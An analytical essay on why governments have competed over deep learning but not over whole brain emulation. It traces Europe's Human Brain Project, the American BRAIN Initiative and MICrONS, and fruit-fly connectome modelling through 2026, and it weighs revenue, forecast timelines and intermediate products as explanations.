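# Why states race over deep learning rather than brain emulation

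## Deep learning, whole brain emulation and what counts as a race between states

Deep learning and whole brain emulation are two approaches to building a machine with the abilities of a human mind. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, trains artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Whole brain emulation would instead copy an existing mind by building a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, or of a species' typical brain, and so its behaviour.

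Governments have competed openly over deep learning since the mid-2010s. No government is publicly known to be racing to emulate a human brain, although Europe promised €1 billion to a brain simulation project in 2013. Part of the reason may be what each technology yields before it is finished, which depends on how it works.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, which may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and sends the outcome to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. In training, the computer gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces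 the error. If L is the error and w is one of the weights, each step replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the text that comes next.

An image network learns what a face looks like without a programmer describing one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the early layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter stage, post-training, then adapts the model to particular uses. Compute, the processing power used to train and run a model, is therefore a large part of the cost, and building a leading system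 from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Since the error falls in small steps, a developer can stop early and still have something that partly works. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by the ZGCM Team at China's Zhongguancun Academy, gives an unusually full record of this. The team saved 54 copies of a mid-sized language model during its main training run and gave each copy the same tests, with no further training. Each score below is a percentage averaged over five neighbouring copies.

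| Test | Start of run | About a quarter through | About 60% through | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 26 | 48 | 57 | 60 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12 | 39 | 57 | 59 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

Blind guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, gives a score of 25%. By 60% of the way through training, the model had made 92% of its eventual gain in general knowledge and about three quarters of its gain in programming. These figures probably understate what a smaller budget can buy, because a developer with less money can plan a short run from the start, which works better than stopping a long one early. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models paused partway through a long run with models whose training was planned for that shorter length, and the paused models did consistently worse.

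Test scores are limited evidence of usefulness, and nobody would pay much for a model that gets two fifths of its answers wrong. Small networks trained for one job are better evidence. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested compact language models tuned to extract the relations between the people and things mentioned in a text. One with 360 million weights took about 0.12 seconds per extraction on an ordinary processor, with no graphics chip. A ministry could use such a model today to index an archive, even though the model can do little else.

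### What it takes to emulate a brain

The vocabulary of brain emulation comes largely from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of detail, so that the outward behaviour follows from them.

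They also gave a stricter version. A system in state x(t) at time t, with input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns each state into visible output. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, whatever rule it runs. It emulates the first only if its own rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Real brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until the copy diverges from the original, so no model could pass this test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

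*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory, or report that there was none. Brain simulations, which model brain activity without necessarily reproducing the workings of a real brain, can fall anywhere between the diary model and an emulation. On the report's scale, a model moves from pure simulation towards full emulation as it incorporates real wiring, more cell types and more realistic neurons.

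Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three parts: recording, mapping and modelling. In recording, researchers measure what neurons do in a living animal, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, and software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In modelling, researchers represent each neuron as a set of equations, and a computer runs them all together. Researchers use the recordings to set adjustable values in the equations, such as how quickly a cell recovers after firing or how strongly one cell drives another.

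Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation requires a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the "local update rules" by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Emulation is feasible only if there is some level of detail below which the rest can safely be ignored, and nobody knows where that level lies. Most experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that it was somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside individual cells.

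### Why the wiring is not enough

A connectome lists the connections between neurons but not the update rules. The worm *C. elegans* shows how much those rules matter. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but there is still no good computer model of the worm. Computing power has not been the obstacle. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

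In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well the map predicts the responses of individual neurons. They switched on neurons one at a time in 113 worms, watched how the others responded, and compared the results for 23,433 pairs of neurons with predictions from a model built from the wiring. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall agreement was poor, even after the team adjusted the strength of every wired connection to fit the measurements. Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to, and the map doesn't show these signals.

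A network's wiring is often not enough to determine how it behaves. Beiran found this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* by comparing pairs of networks that share every connection but differ in the properties of their cells. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) gave a model the true wiring of the fruit fly's visual system and random values for everything else. The model predicted well whether cells respond more to light or dark, but poorly which direction of movement they respond to. When the team used deep learning to set those values by training the model on a visual task, it predicted both.

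*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published in 2024, describes a model that applies one very simple firing rule across the whole fly brain. Without any training, the model gives usable predictions about the circuits for feeding and grooming. As Schons points out, most of that virtual brain stayed silent while it ran, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

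The missing rules matter most for learning. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) modelled the part of the fly's brain that learns to associate smells with reward and punishment, and compared the real wiring with a shuffled version. When Liu tuned each version's cell properties freely, the real wiring remembered better. When those properties were restricted to values that measurements in flies allow, it remembered worse, and at the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, it failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so Liu attributes the failure to the model rather than the wiring. Other findings in the study, including one about the fly's sense of direction, held however the cells were tuned. A map can therefore settle some questions about a brain, but a model of a human mind that could not form a memory would be of little use. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a sympathetic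 review of the field, call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

### What a state would gain, and what counts as a race

A finished human emulation could matter a great deal to a government. It would be software, so its owner could copy it, and on fast enough hardware it could think faster than the person it came from. A state with one emulated cryptographer or weapons engineer could in principle have ten thousand. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, and one of their levels of success is an emulation that can do everything some normal human job requires. The first emulations would probably fall short of this. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors even with the simplest neurons, and expects the earliest emulations to be generic, built from many people's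 data. A generic brain would have no professional skills until it was taught them.

States are racing for a technology when their governments spend money or impose restrictions because of what a rival is doing with the same technology. A technology could matter to states without their racing for it. Motives are hard to observe, but a race should leave evidence: official texts that name the rival, budgets that rise after the rival acts, and measures to deny the rival the inputs it needs.

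Some of these traces are better evidence than others. Naming a rival is easy, and officials who want money have good reason to do it. A budget may rise after a foreign breakthrough for reasons that predate it. Denial is stronger evidence, because a government that bars exports also hurts its own companies and is unlikely to do so unless it takes the rival seriously. A secret programme might leave no trace, so a lack of evidence can only rule out an open race. Some writers doubt that AI itself is a race between states, which is a good reason to look for these traces instead of relying on the word "race".

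### Three explanations

One explanation for the difference is that deep learning led to products people visibly paid for, and these sales attracted governments' interest. If this is right, the revenue should have come before the surge of state interest.

Another argument is that governments plan in budget cycles, and officials may have stopped listening to forecasters who keep postponing the arrival of emulation. This argument is less obvious than it looks, because in 2008 some people thought emulation was the more predictable of the two goals. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined end point and could perhaps be reached by extending existing technology, whereas for AI there was no clear measure of how far away success was.

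The last explanation is about intermediate products, which a research programme yields before it reaches its final goal. A half-trained or small network can already sort documents, while half of an emulated brain may do nothing a ministry wants done. Emulation research does have partial results, but their intended users are scientists and clinicians. The 2008 roadmap calls a complete brain scan or a database of a brain's parts useful in itself, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the hope that doctors could test treatments on brain models. This explanation depends on whether a government could use the partial result for its own purposes, even if nobody sells it.

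Four questions follow for any government programme in either field: whether there was revenue, how near its backers said the goal was, what a government could use before reaching it, and whether another government responded. The last answer shows whether a race took place, and the other three help explain why it did or didn't.

By the early 2020s deep learning had paying customers, results arriving ahead of many forecasts and tools that armies could use. Emulation had none of these, so comparing the two cannot show which of the three conditions led states to race. The field of emulation is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so governments may have ignored it simply because they had never heard of it. Technologies that met some of the conditions but not others are more informative. Japan's fifth-generation computer project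 of the 1980s and the present competition over quantum computers both drew in governments before there was much of a market. If rivals responded to those programmes anyway, a race can begin without revenue, and more of the explanation must lie in how near the goal seemed and what a government could do with the work in the meantime.

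## Europe's Human Brain Project and the talk of a brain race, 2005–2023

Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, grew out of a computer model of a small piece of rat brain. In May 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) describes its target as a column of rat cortex, about 100,000 neurons that neuroscientists considered a working unit of the brain. Markram's team aimed to build a model of the column from the bottom up and run it on a supercomputer.

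By 2009 the team had simulated parts of a rat brain. That July Markram told a conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 860,000 times as many as the rat column. Markram presented the artificial brain mainly as a way to find treatments for mental illness.

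### How the Commission came to pay for it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already called for ideas on this scale in April 2009. It wanted "flagships", research programmes costing about €100 million a year for ten years. They were part of its funding for future information technology, so the brain project had to compete as a computing project. The Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) describes the contest. Researchers submitted 21 eligible proposals, and the Commission paid six teams to develop theirs in detail. The rivals included robot companions and sensors that need no power supply. A panel of scientists, industrialists and policy advisers judged the plans on their science, feasibility and value to Europe. In January 2013 the Commission chose two winners: the Human Brain Project, under Markram, and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

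The European Commission expected industry to benefit from the Human Brain Project. Its press release *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013) predicted better diagnosis and new drugs, as well as new kinds of supercomputing and devices modelled on the brain. It said these devices would overcome the limits of existing computers on energy use and reliability, and prepare the way for "systems with brain-like intelligence". At the announcement, Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the Commission, urged governments to agree a large research budget "to keep Europe competitive". That budget was still under negotiation, so Kroes had a reason to talk about competition whether or not anyone was competing in brain research.

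Descriptions of the Human Brain Project's goal varied. In the original grant proposal, quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the ultimate aim was "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". This is a looser goal than whole brain emulation, because a machine could match those capabilities without copying any brain's inner workings. Markram went further and said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. In 2014, European Commission staff wrote of a "realistic computer model of the brain by 2023".

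### The brain race of 2013

Talk of a race began within weeks of the award. On 18 February 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration was preparing a project to map the activity of the human brain. Dice's *U.S. Joins Google, Microsoft in "Brain Race"*, an article on a technology careers site, compared the project to the space race and predicted that the United States would compete with Europe. It also noted that Europe's project was the only one on record. In June the journal *Annals of Neurology* published an item titled *First volley in the brain race?* (2013), with a subtitle about whether the Americans would catch up.

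By then the United States had its own programme, the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama had announced in April to develop tools for recording and mapping brain activity. Obama said in *BRAIN Initiative Announcement* (2013) that the "next job-creating discoveries" should come from the United States, and not from China, India or Germany. He was arguing for research spending in general. The line came at the end of a complaint about budget cuts at American laboratories, and he went straight on to solar power and electric cars. He did not mention the Human Brain Project or the EU, and Kroes named no rival in her statement.

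The Commission proposed the flagships four years before Obama's speech and picked the winners nine weeks before it, so Europe cannot have been spending in response to the United States. Influence in the other direction is possible. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the European project had "spurred the creation of competing, well-funded neuroscience initiatives" in the United States and China. Their only evidence was the order of events, and their point was the irony that Europe had prompted others to invest in neuroscience while cutting its own investment. The United States mostly funded instruments, which counts against a direct response, since a government that wanted to beat Europe to a simulated brain would have funded simulation. At most, Europe's announcement may have made it easier for American scientists to get their own proposal approved.

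Neither the European nor the American programme tried to hold the other back. The European consortium included American, Japanese and Chinese institutions from early on. In March 2014 officials from both programmes said they would collaborate, according to Scientific American's *Brain-Mapping Projects to Join Forces*. Kathy Hudson, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, said the goal was to cover as much ground as possible without duplicating work. The programmes suited each other because the Europeans needed data for their model and the Americans needed a way to organise the data they expected to collect. By September, however, the partners were still only planning workshops for 2015.

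Governments could seek a technological lead and still want to cooperate. In a written answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the French government said that the Commission had designed such projects to keep Europe's technological lead, but that Europe could also seek synergies with the American initiative. The Commission was more guarded about collaborating on products. Its staff wrote that, "for reasons of industrial competitiveness", collaboration outside the EU would probably focus on the research parts of the flagships. This was the closest Europe came in this case to withholding anything from a rival, and it applied equally to the graphene and brain flagships. There was some rivalry over jobs and prestige, but no race between states.

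### The neuroscientists' revolt

The Human Brain Project was in trouble within a year of its launch. Many of the neuroscientists who joined had doubted that a large simulation made sense yet. Frégnac and Laurent, two of them, say they joined because an opportunity on this scale seemed unlikely to come again, and they trusted that the details would be resolved. In 2014, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee drew up a plan for the next phase that dropped research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left.

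On 7 July neuroscientists from across Europe published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach too narrow, criticised its management and asked for an independent review. If the Commission refused, they wanted it to give the money to individual neuroscientists instead, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partnering grants. More than 500 people had signed within three days, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and the number later passed 800.

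The pledge was a serious threat because the Commission had promised only about half of the €1 billion. National governments and private funders were to provide the rest, mostly through grants that scientists around Europe would have to win and bring to the project. If neuroscientists stayed away, the project would lose their data and much of its budget.

Frégnac and Laurent objected on scientific grounds that a large model is useful only if measurements constrain it and it tests a definite hypothesis. In 2014 nobody had a detailed connectome of a human brain to guide the model, laboratories stored their data in incompatible formats, and the project had no hypotheses for its simulations to test. Supporters replied that biologists had once scoffed at the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project, unlike brain simulation, had a well-defined goal and faced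 mostly technical obstacles. Later work on worms and flies has largely supported them, since even a complete wiring diagram leaves much of a brain's behaviour undetermined.

The project's board asked a committee of 27 scientists to mediate. All but two agreed with the critics almost point by point, as Theil (2015) reports in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. They criticised the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. In their March 2015 report, they recommended restoring cognition research and, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), breaking the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems. The board had already voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee. The project later put more of its effort into atlases, shared data and software, and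 simulation became one activity among several.

Theil puts most of the blame on the Commission, which in his view mixed politics with science and chose the winners in private. During the dispute, the Commission's staff called the selection open and transparent. Theil may be right about the procedure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the graphene project won the same contest and caused little controversy. Frégnac and Laurent note that the graphene project gave every subproject leader a seat on its executive board, while three people ran the brain project.

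### What the money bought

The project fell short of its billion euros, ending with €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a retrospective that *Nature* first published in August 2023. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but this appears to be a mistake. The EU grants listed in the Human Brain Project's *HBP at the Halfway Point* (2018), including one then still in planning, add up to €406 million.

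| Period | EU grant (€ million) |
|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | 54 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | 89 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | 88 |
| January 2018 to December 2023 (computing infrastructure) | 25 |
| April 2020 to March 2023 | 150 |

National governments and other partners supplied roughly €200 million of an expected €500 million, a gap that made up about three quarters of the total shortfall. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to join. The United States and Japan had just started their own brain programmes, so this reluctance suggests that European governments did not believe they were in a race to simulate a brain.

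Only €54 million of the EU's money, about 13%, went to the phase that began under Markram's plan, and part of that paid for other things. The rest came after the overhaul. The EU therefore spent far less than a billion euros on the attempt to simulate a brain as Markram conceived it, though people often describe the project as a billion-euro attempt to do so.

The project's best-known result is an atlas of the human brain. Researchers sliced donated brains into sections 0.02 millimetres thick, stained the cells and combined the images into more than 200 three-dimensional maps, which allow for differences between individuals. The maps revealed six previously unknown regions in the front of the brain. The atlas is part of EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists can find data, run models and book time on supercomputers. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended. In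 March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep the platform running, then reopened the call for proposals and granted the money for 2024 to 2026.

The project's epilepsy models come closest to everyday use. For each patient, researchers build a network from brain scans and assign each point equations that can produce a seizure. They then adjust the model until it reproduces recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The adjusted values suggest where the seizures start, which could help a surgeon decide what to remove. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether this improves surgery, but it had not yet reported results when Pipa and colleagues finished their review in July 2024. These brain simulations capture how seizures spread through a patient's brain but don't capture anything the patient knows.

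The project also supported neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. Karlheinz Meier, one of the project's directors, told Physics Today that a machine in Heidelberg could compress a day of brain activity into ten seconds (*The brain is big science*, 2013). The project's two chip systems, BrainScaleS in Heidelberg and SpiNNaker in Britain, existed before 2013, but the project paid for the software that opened them to outside users and helped develop a second generation. A company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker2 and has run pilots with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon. But as Pipa and colleagues note, industrial AI took off during the project's ten years, and most of that work ran on graphics processors. The market the Commission had hoped for in brain-like intelligence went mostly to deep learning on ordinary chips.

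The Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain. Pipa and colleagues write that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual cells, so simulating learning, which takes hours or days, is not feasible. The project's whole-brain models are much coarser and still cannot represent thinking.

Opinions of the project differ sharply. Frégnac, a critic within the project, told *Nature* in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. Pipa and the four other experts on the Commission's review panel were far more positive. They credited the project with a new way of doing neuroscience and praised the atlas, the chips and the epilepsy work, but found that its early research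 on cognition had produced no major breakthroughs. In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, welcomed the review and said the vision had been to use digital tools to change how scientists study the brain. Markram also told *Nature* that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

The two sides mostly judge the project against different goals. Pipa and colleagues took its objective to be a shared research infrastructure, which it delivered. Wolf and Frégnac wanted a better understanding of the brain, which was also among the original promises. The goal that matters for emulation is the Commission's realistic computer model by 2023. The project failed to produce one, and nothing in the review suggests otherwise.

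### Why no other government followed

The Commission's investment shows that a government can spend heavily on a technology with no customers in sight. It does not show that such spending can start a race, because no other government responded with similar spending. The case is compatible with the view that states wait for visible revenue before they race, but it gives that view little support.

Neither a missed deadline nor the revolt against the project can explain why American and European officials chose to collaborate in March 2014. Markram's target did slip from 2019 to 2023, and the overhauled project no longer centred on meeting it, but when the officials made their choice, the official deadline was still nine years away and the open letter four months away. Private doubts might explain it. *Physics Today* had already found many scientists in 2013 who thought the project promised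 too much, and American officials may have agreed with them. A near date was even useful in some ways. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

The case best fits the argument about intermediate products. The project's results were useful mainly to neuroscientists and surgeons. Neuromorphic chips were the exception, and the US military had shown interest in them early, when the defence department started a programme on brain-inspired electronics in November 2008, before the flagship contest began. Such chips borrow principles from the brain but do not require copying one, so a government that wanted them could fund them directly without also funding a brain simulation.

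By 2015, an official in another capital could have concluded either that a simulated brain was a long way off, or that neuroscientists had rejected a badly run project and that a better-run one might have worked. The open letter is closer to the second conclusion, since its signatories complained about narrowness and management and thought that understanding the brain deserved a large collective investment. Frégnac and Laurent's objections about missing data support the first. The project's later history can't fully settle the matter, because nobody there attempted Markram's plan at full scale after 2015. Still, eight more years under better management did not produce a model that could think or learn, which suggests that the project was held back less by poor management than by how far off a simulated brain was.

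Officials could not have measured that distance themselves. They depended on neuroscientists, hundreds of whom had just signed a public protest. Developers of deep learning faced sceptics too, but they could answer with a test score from a half-finished system, while Markram had no partial result of that kind.

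## American brain mapping, from the BRAIN Initiative to the fruit fly models of 2026

President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative on 2 April 2013. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), researchers would develop tools to watch cells and circuits interact "at the speed of thought", and the ultimate purpose was to treat, cure or prevent disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and traumatic brain injury. The initiative did not aim to build a brain. The economic case for it rested on a comparison with genetics. Obama had told Congress that February that every dollar spent on mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy.

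Three agencies shared $110 million in the first year. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, received the most, at $50 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, received $40 million, and the National Science Foundation $20 million. DARPA's stated interests included "a new generation of information processing systems" and better treatment for soldiers with post-traumatic stress, brain injuries and memory loss. By October it had settled on deep brain stimulation, Physics Today reported, a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into the brain. This requires neither a complete map of the brain nor a working model of it, so the military had a use for brain research from the start that did not involve emulation.

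The $40 million added less than 1% to the $5.5 billion NIH already spent each year on neuroscience. Thomas Insel, who ran its mental health institute, told Physics Today that the money still made a difference because proposals to develop tools did badly in the ordinary grants system. He also said that nobody had really spelled out the initiative's total budget or time scale. Unlike Europe's Human Brain Project, the American programme had no deadline for finishing a brain, so it could not lose support by missing one.

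Private donors promised almost as much as the government. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, expected to spend more than $60 million a year on related projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a medical charity, pledged at least $30 million a year and the Kavli Foundation about $4 million. HHMI's Janelia campus in Virginia later produced much of the raw material for the fly maps, which is one reason those maps are poor evidence of what the American government wanted.

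### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

One American programme did pay for brain mapping in the hope of better AI. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in the mid-2010s and planned to spend about $100 million on it over five years. Image-recognition networks at the time needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn a new object, whereas an animal may need to see it only once. IARPA bet that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats some basic circuit that makes this possible. If scientists recorded and mapped a patch of cortex in enough detail, they might find the circuit's rules, which programmers could then write into learning software.

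IARPA hired three teams in 2016. The one that produced the main map combined Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton University. Baylor researchers showed a mouse video clips while a microscope recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the parts of its brain that handle vision. The Allen Institute then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. At Princeton, software traced the cells from slice to slice, and people corrected some of its work. The team published its main results in April 2025. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It covers roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

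The map is valuable because it combines activity and wiring from the same animal, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as exceptionally rare. The team used both to show that neurons that respond to similar features of a scene tend to connect to one another, even across visual areas. Another group in the project trained a deep learning model on recordings from several mice. The model could predict how a new mouse's neurons would respond to kinds of video that were not in its training data.

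IARPA got less of what it had set out to buy. The clearest gain for AI came in 2019, well before the map was finished, when Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image classifier while penalising it for representing pictures very differently from a mouse's visual cortex. The classifier matched an ordinary network on clean images, did considerably better on noisy ones, and was harder to fool with images altered to cause mistakes. Such a classifier could be useful to an intelligence agency that sorts poor-quality photographs. But Li and colleagues had used recordings of neural activity, which are much cheaper to obtain than a wiring diagram, and the wiring has not led to any widely used learning algorithm. By 2025 language models could pick up a new task from a few examples, but that ability came from larger networks and more text.

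The software for tracing neurons and correcting the traces was useful too, though mainly to other neuroscientists, who later applied it to the fly. Anyone can download the MICrONS data for free, including researchers in rival countries. A government that saw the cortex as the key to beating a competitor in AI would have had reason to withhold at least some of the data.

### From a fly's wiring to a fly with a body

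In October 2024 a consortium led from Princeton published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. No earlier map of a whole adult brain had nearly as many cells. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at HHMI's Janelia campus, supplied the 21 million images used to make it, according to *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. HHMI therefore paid for the images, while the BRAIN Initiative helped to pay for tracing the neurons in them. The slow part was proofreading, in which scientists and volunteers around the world checked the software's work. Digitising the wiring took five years in all, according to Schons.

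A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had already used the wiring to build the feeding model published the same year. The researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the virtual taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each virtual neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether each connection excited or inhibited it. The patterns of activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This was a success for the idea that a map can predict behaviour, but only for simple responses to touch or taste.

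In 2025, researchers at Google, Janelia and Harvard released ZAPBench, a public test of how well models can forecast activity in the brain of a larval zebrafish. These fish are transparent, so a microscope can image nearly the whole brain at once. The team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one animal while it responded to a series of visual scenes. Anyone can train a model on part of the recording and test it on the rest. The early entries beat simple guesses, such as assuming that activity will stay the same, but left plenty of room for improvement. The team is also mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let modellers check whether knowing the connections improves the forecasts.

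A shared test gives outsiders a score to follow, which Markram's project lacked when its critics revolted. The score is a limited guide to emulation, because a pure simulation could also do well. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests that also cover behaviour in a body and the response when an experimenter interferes with particular cells. They report that several larval zebrafish brains have been imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses, and that proofreading is under way.

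In March 2026 Eon Systems, a private company that wants to build brain emulations, connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. The brain model was based on the 2024 feeding model. Events in a virtual world stimulated its sensory neurons, its output moved the body, and the movement changed what it sensed. This goes further than sending sugar signals to an isolated brain model, but it is hard to tell by watching the fly how much the brain model contributes. Any simulated fly needs software to turn a command such as "walk forward" into the movement of six legs, and good software will make the fly look lifelike even if the brain model contributes little. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to silence particular neurons in the model and in living flies, and compare how behavior changes.

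Part of the difficulty was that the 2024 map covers only the brain. A fly's legs and wings are controlled by its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, so in a model based on that map the signals stop at the neck. The map of a male fly published on 3 September 2026 covers both. It has 166,700 neurons, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Google worked on it with Janelia and others, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it "the largest brain map to date". One of the leading groups was at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, a British public laboratory, which stresses in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) that biologists can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse. This could help explain behaviour that differs between the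 sexes, such as courtship. An American charity, an American company and the British state all contributed to the map, so it would be difficult to say which country had won.

Bock, whose images made the 2024 map possible, has no plans to map a bigger brain. According to the Transmitter article, he wants to use a $19 million project to give biologists without their own equipment access to the microscopy, mostly for small comparative studies. Few people are available to work on larger brains. Fewer than 500 work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the world total exceeds 5,000 even when they include the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

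### What the fly models lack

The most serious gap is learning. Every connection in the feeding model has a fixed strength, so the thousandth drop of virtual sugar has the same effect as the first. Schons argues that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, wiring that changes with experience, and certain non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

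Better maps alone won't show how an animal's connections change, because a connectome records only the connections it had at the moment of death. To learn that, researchers need long recordings from living animals, ideally from before and after they learn something, and such recordings are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The shortfall in recording grows quickly with brain size. By Schons's figures, the best optical methods read about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Covering a whole mouse brain fast enough would take 14 billion a second, 700 times as many.

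Chemistry is missing too. Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but little about which molecules it contains, which affect how strong the connection is. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave when, for example, an animal is hungry or frightened. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest gathering data on activity, wiring and molecules together from individual worms, fish and flies, then finding out which parts a model can do without.

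That is a sensible plan for science, but it offers a government very little in the meantime. A fly model that cannot learn contains only what researchers built into it. A defence ministry that wanted a small drone to steer like an insect could more easily study the relevant circuit or train an ordinary network. Besides medical uses, the Allen Institute mentions only the possibility of better AI that uses less energy. In May 2026 it reported that scientists thought full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish could be three to eight years away. The first to be finished would greatly interest biologists, but it is uncertain whether it would interest anyone else.

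### The price of a mouse brain

Schons now thinks that all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, so cost may not explain why governments hold back. A 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was far higher. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years.

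| | Wellcome estimate, 2023 | Schons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | included in total |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | included in total |
| Total | about $7–21 billion | about $100 million |
| Time | up to 17 years | about 5 years |

Schons attributes the fall to three methods. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until the brain is 20 times its normal size, so light microscopes can pick out details that used to require electron microscopes. Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour under the microscope. If the software loses track of a thin branch, it can match the colours on either side of the break, so a person doesn't have to decide. Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, uses AI to do much of the proofreading, at about 67,200 cubic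 microns of tissue an hour.

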